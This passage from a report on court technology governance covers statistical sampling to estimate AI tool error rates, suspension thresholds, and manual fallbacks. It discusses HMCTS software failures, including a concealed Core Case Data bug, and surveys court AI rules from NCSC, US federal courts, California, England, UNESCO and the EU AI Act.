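Suppose staff and the tool each give a yes-or-no answer on 1,000 files and disagree on 80. A senior attorney reads those 80 without knowing which answer came from the tool, and finds that the tool was right in 50 and the staff in 30. On the other 920 files they were either both right or both wrong, so the tool made 20 fewer errors than the staff. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 3% of the time. The attorney should also read a sample of the 920, because comparing the answers doesn't catch mistakes that both made.

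A pilot in which staff don't see the tool's output can't measure how they will behave once they do. The court can measure this in a second stage by showing the output in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the others, as Dane County did with its risk score.

Courts under pressure to modernise sometimes cut pilots short. HM Courts & Tribunals Service (HMCTS) runs the courts in England and Wales. Local Government Lawyer's *HMCTS reform programme is making progress but has put avoidable pressure* reports the National Audit Office's finding that HMCTS introduced Common Platform, a case-management system for criminal courts, nationally after only partly evaluating one early site and without completing robust technical testing. The system sometimes disrupted live hearings, and because of IT problems, some offenders did not get the electronic tags they should have worn. HMCTS seems to have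 become more careful since. Its *Annual Report 2026* (2026) describes pausing the rollout of a digital service for private family cases to act on feedback from judges and the first sites.

### Setting limits on use

An approval should name the task, the types of case, the permitted users and the version of the software. How strict these limits should be depends mainly on the harm an error could cause. The National Center for State Courts, a non-profit that advises American state courts, sorts uses into four levels of risk.

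| Level | Example | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | AI features in a word processor | General supervision |
| Moderate | Legal research, drafting opinions | A person verifies each output |
| High | Risk predictions and other outputs that affect legal rights | A person reviews closely and makes the decision |
| Unacceptable | Judging whether a witness is credible | Courts should not use AI |

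The table's risk categories overlap. NCSC rates drafting an opinion as a moderate risk, but it also treats AI as unacceptable where even a first draft could improperly influence the final decision, "even if subconsciously". Research on anchoring suggests that many drafts could do that. An administrator therefore can't give a drafting tool one classification for every use, and might allow it for scheduling orders but not for child custody.

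Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research software and runs an AI policy consortium with NCSC, similarly says that a scheduling tool's risk is usually minimal but can rise depending on how the tool is used. For example, a program that assigns courtrooms poses little risk, but the risk is greater if someone uses it to decide which jailed defendants wait longest for a hearing.

Each new version must pass the pilot's tests again before staff use it, so the court should keep its pilot files and the correct answers. The contract should require the vendor to announce updates in advance.

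### How many outputs to check

Once the tool is in use, the court has to keep checking its outputs, and a clean sample proves less than it seems to. Suppose a clerk checks 300 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting this chance equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099.

The court can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, meaning that a tool with a higher rate would get through the same number of checks without an error less than one time in twenty. When no errors are found, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3.

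If unusual cases make up 2% of the docket, the clerk's 300 outputs included only about six of them. The same calculation for six gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 0.39.

The tool could be wrong in as many as 39% of unusual cases, and the clerk would still have had a 5% chance of finding nothing. (The approximation gives 50% here, because it works badly for small samples.)

The court has to sample unusual cases separately. If the tool makes no errors in a random sample of 59 unusual cases, its error rate on such cases is probably below 5%. If 2% of the docket is unusual, a random sample of all cases would need about 2,950 outputs to include that many.

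When the court combines the two samples, it has to weight them by each type of case's share of the docket. Suppose the clerk finds 3 errors in 300 routine outputs (1%) and 15 in 60 unusual ones (25%). Adding them up gives 18 errors in 360, or 5%, which is far too high because unusual cases are a sixth of the sample but only 2% of the docket. The overall rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 25% = 1.48%. The court should also publish the two separate rates, because the overall rate doesn't describe the risk in either type of case.

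Staff need a way to recognise unusual cases without relying on the tool. They can use facts already on file, such as a handwritten form, an amended claim, a party without a lawyer, or events before a recent change in the law. No such list will be complete, so staff also have to keep checking a random sample of the other cases. If a clerk checks 300 cases and finds no errors, the true error rate is below about 1% if the clerk catches every error, but below about 1.4% if the clerk catches only 70% of them.

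### One tool in many courts

If a hundred judges each have an independent 5% chance of misreading a new statute, about five will misread it. Their rulings will conflict with the others, which gives lawyers a reason to appeal. If all hundred judges instead rely on one tool with a 5% chance of misreading the statute, the average is still five wrong readings, but there is a 95% chance that no court gets it wrong and a 5% chance that every court does. When every court is wrong, the rulings agree and nothing looks wrong. Real judges' errors are only partly independent, because judges read the same textbooks and follow the same appeal courts.

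Defenders of shared tools reply that a common error is easier to find, as it was with Form E, and that one repair fixes it everywhere. This is a good argument if courts share what they find. Suppose 50 courts use the same version and each checks six unusual outputs. If none finds an error, each court's own checks put an upper limit of 39% on the error rate for such outputs, while pooling all 300 checks lowers the limit to about 1%. Pooling doesn't help with a problem peculiar to one county, though, and it does nothing if the body that runs the software doesn't disclose faults.

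### The software fault that hid evidence in English courts

In 2018, HMCTS introduced Core Case Data, which holds the files of civil, family and tribunal cases. A fault in the system could hide documents and data fields when several people worked on the same file at once, for instance by uploading documents. A judge might not have known that anything was missing. The fault did not involve AI, but it shows how a shared tool can fail under a condition that its builders had not handled.

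The public learned of the bug in August 2025 from the BBC's *Courts service 'covered up' IT bug that caused evidence to go missing*, which drew on a leaked internal report from November 2024. The investigators found that senior technical staff had warned of problems since 2019 and that HMCTS took several years to react. Managers decided not to tell judges and lawyers because they thought doing so would be "more likely to cause more harm than good".

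A March 2024 briefing for the chief executive at first rated an effect on case outcomes as "very likely". Staff then reviewed some of the last three months of benefit appeals, identified 609 cases with possible problems, and examined 109 of them. They found one with a potentially significant impact, and HMCTS concluded that the risk was low and "no further checks" were needed.

The sample could not support that conclusion. Even if staff had picked the 109 at random, one serious case among them would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%, or 30 of the 609. The sample also covered only three months of a fault that, according to the Law Gazette, probably arose in 2020 and lasted until January 2025.

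HMCTS told the Law Gazette that only a small number of documents had been inaccessible and that people could have found them elsewhere, such as in the parties' own bundles. That answer is reasonable where both sides have lawyers. *Tribunals service covered up bug that destroyed social security appeal evidence*, published by the claimant advice site Benefits and Work, points out that most people in social security appeals have no representative. They are less likely to notice that a medical report is missing from the judge's screen.

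After the BBC's report, HMCTS used new digital tools to analyse about 700,000 cases from the whole period. In October 2025, justice minister Sarah Sackman (2025) gave Parliament the first results in *Social Security and Child Support Tribunal*. Staff had reviewed 455 potentially affected cases and found one with a missing document that the judge confirmed could have changed the outcome. HMCTS offered the parties a chance to ask for a rehearing. Two months earlier, it had told the BBC that parties and judges "always had access to the documents they needed".

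The Independent applied the rate of one in 455 to all 700,000 cases and suggested that about 1,500 might be affected. But HMCTS had drawn the 455 from cases it already suspected, so the rate can't be used to estimate how many of the rest were affected. This is the same mistake as combining routine and unusual samples without weighting them.

In its 2026 annual report, HMCTS says 0.002% of cases were affected but does not give the total number of cases. If the total is the 700,000 it analysed, 14 were affected. HMCTS has repaired the fault and added monitoring and alerts. The harm was probably small, and the HMCTS insiders who compared the affair to Horizon were probably exaggerating its scale. But managers could not have known the harm would be small when they stopped checking in 2024. Telling judges that documents might be missing would have been an easy precaution, since judges could then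 have asked both sides whether the file was complete.

### When to stop using a tool

A court should decide when it will suspend a tool before launching it, while nobody has a bad result to excuse. It should suspend the tool immediately for some errors, such as an invented authority in an issued order or evidence missing from a judge's screen. For ordinary errors, it can set a threshold. For example, a court that tolerates a 2% error rate could check 100 random outputs a month and suspend the tool if six or more are wrong.

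| True error rate | Chance of suspension in a given month |
|---|---|
| 2% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 8% | 82% |

This rule would suspend an acceptable tool about once every five years. It would probably catch a rise in the error rate to 8% in the first month, but a rise to 5% could easily go unnoticed for a month or two, with a 77% chance of being caught within three months. A limit of five errors would catch problems sooner but raise more false alarms. Unusual cases need a separate sample and limit.

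Suspending the tool does not correct decisions it has already affected, so the court needs a record of which version handled each case to find those decisions and tell the parties. In November 2025 a defect in the software for asylum appeals stopped HMCTS from processing applications for help with fees. The system treated people who were entitled to a waiver as if they had failed to pay, and up to 95 appeals may have been wrongly struck out. HMCTS reinstated them all and says it has improved the checks it runs before new software goes live. Reinstating an appeal is a fairly complete remedy if the person is still in the country, but a court cannot undo a month in jail. A tool used for detention therefore needs a stricter limit.

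### Keeping a manual route

A court can safely suspend a tool only if staff can do the work without it. In May 2025 a cyber-attack on the Legal Aid Agency cut HMCTS off from the government benefits database that it used to help decide who qualified for a fee waiver. Staff switched to manual checks and accepted other evidence until the connection came back.

Staffing is usually the harder part of planning for a tool's failure. Suppose a court handles 200 applications a week, and a tool cuts the staff time for each from 30 minutes to 10. The work falls from 100 hours a week to about 33, and the court reduces its staffing to 40 hours a week. If the tool fails, the team can process only 80 applications a week, so the backlog grows by 120 a week and reaches 960 after eight weeks. The approval should name the staff who would return to this work and the cases they would take first. Those staff should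 process some applications by hand every month to stay in practice.

The law may not require courts to keep a manual alternative to a digital tool. Computer Weekly's *High Court dismisses judicial review against eVisa system* describes two people whose online immigration records were wrong or inaccessible for six and nine months. During that time they could not claim benefits they were entitled to, and the Home Office refused to give them any other proof of status. In 2026 the High Court ruled that the refusal was lawful, although the judge accepted that such faults cause real difficulties. The case concerned an immigration system, but judges could apply the same reasoning to a litigant's challenge to a court's digital-only procedure.

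### What current rules require

Few of the current rules for courts require anyone to test a tool, and even fewer provide for an outsider to check compliance. NCSC's *AI Readiness for the State Courts* (2025) is among the more practical. It covers governance, choosing a first project, procurement and then a feedback cycle, but no chapter is devoted to withdrawing a tool. NCSC has no power over state courts, so they can ignore it.

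The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts distributed interim AI guidance to federal courts on 31 July 2025, eleven days after the Mississippi restraining order. FedScoop reports that the guidance allows courts to use AI, covers buying and securing the tools, and will apply until a task force finishes a more permanent replacement. Even so, almost a quarter of the judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' survey that December had no official AI policy for their chambers.

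California went further by adopting a rule of court on generative AI. *Judicial Branch Administration* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) sets out the rule and a separate standard, both of which took effect on 1 September 2025. *AI Task Force Workstreams* (Judicial Council of California, 2025) describes a model policy that courts can use to comply with the rule. It covers everything that court staff do with generative AI, but covers judges only when they are not deciding cases. Courts may also ban generative AI altogether.

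In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version from December 2023. Acuity Law's *The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Courts And Tribunals* identifies the earlier version's main safeguard as the rule that judges are "personally responsible" for anything produced in their name. This puts the duty on someone with the authority to reject an output, but judges have no way to audit a case-management system, so those who relied on Core Case Data could not have discovered its fault by being more careful.

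UNESCO's *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals* (2025) address AI systems as well as the people who use them. OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary* counts 15 principles, including security, auditability and human oversight. The guidelines are recommendations, so each country decides whether to follow them. A 2023 survey cited by UNESCO (2024) shows the need for some guidance. In it, 44% of people working in justice systems already used AI tools for work, but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training.

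| Rules | Legal force | What they leave to the judge or court | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC risk levels | Advice | Which level a use belongs to | The court itself |
| US federal interim guidance | Internal guidance | Whether to use AI, and for what | Mainly each court |
| California rule and standard | Binding rule, advisory standard | Whether to allow generative AI, and how judges use it in deciding cases | Mainly each court |
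| English judicial guidance | Guidance | How to verify an output | The judge, and a higher court if someone appeals |
| UNESCO guidelines | Recommendations | Whether to adopt them | Nobody, unless a country adopts them |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding, but postponed | The decision in the case | The developer first, then national authorities |

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these that will impose detailed legal duties on developers. Its high-risk category includes AI that helps a court research or interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case, but excludes purely administrative help, such as removing names from judgments. Developers of high-risk systems must manage known risks, keep technical records, build in automatic logging, achieve suitable accuracy and robustness, and design the system so that people can oversee it and stay alert to automation bias. A court that uses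 such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, monitor how it works, and suspend its use if it poses a serious risk.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for court tools and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

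Even then, outside checks will be limited. Developers of court tools will assess their own compliance before they sell a system. National authorities can investigate afterwards, but may not interfere with judges' work on cases. That restriction protects judicial independence but need not prevent an authority from testing the software. The Act will also not cover plain rule-based programs such as the Form E calculator. A court that wants these protections sooner, or for a simpler tool, can write them into its purchase contract, including the right to test each new version and to tell other courts what it finds.
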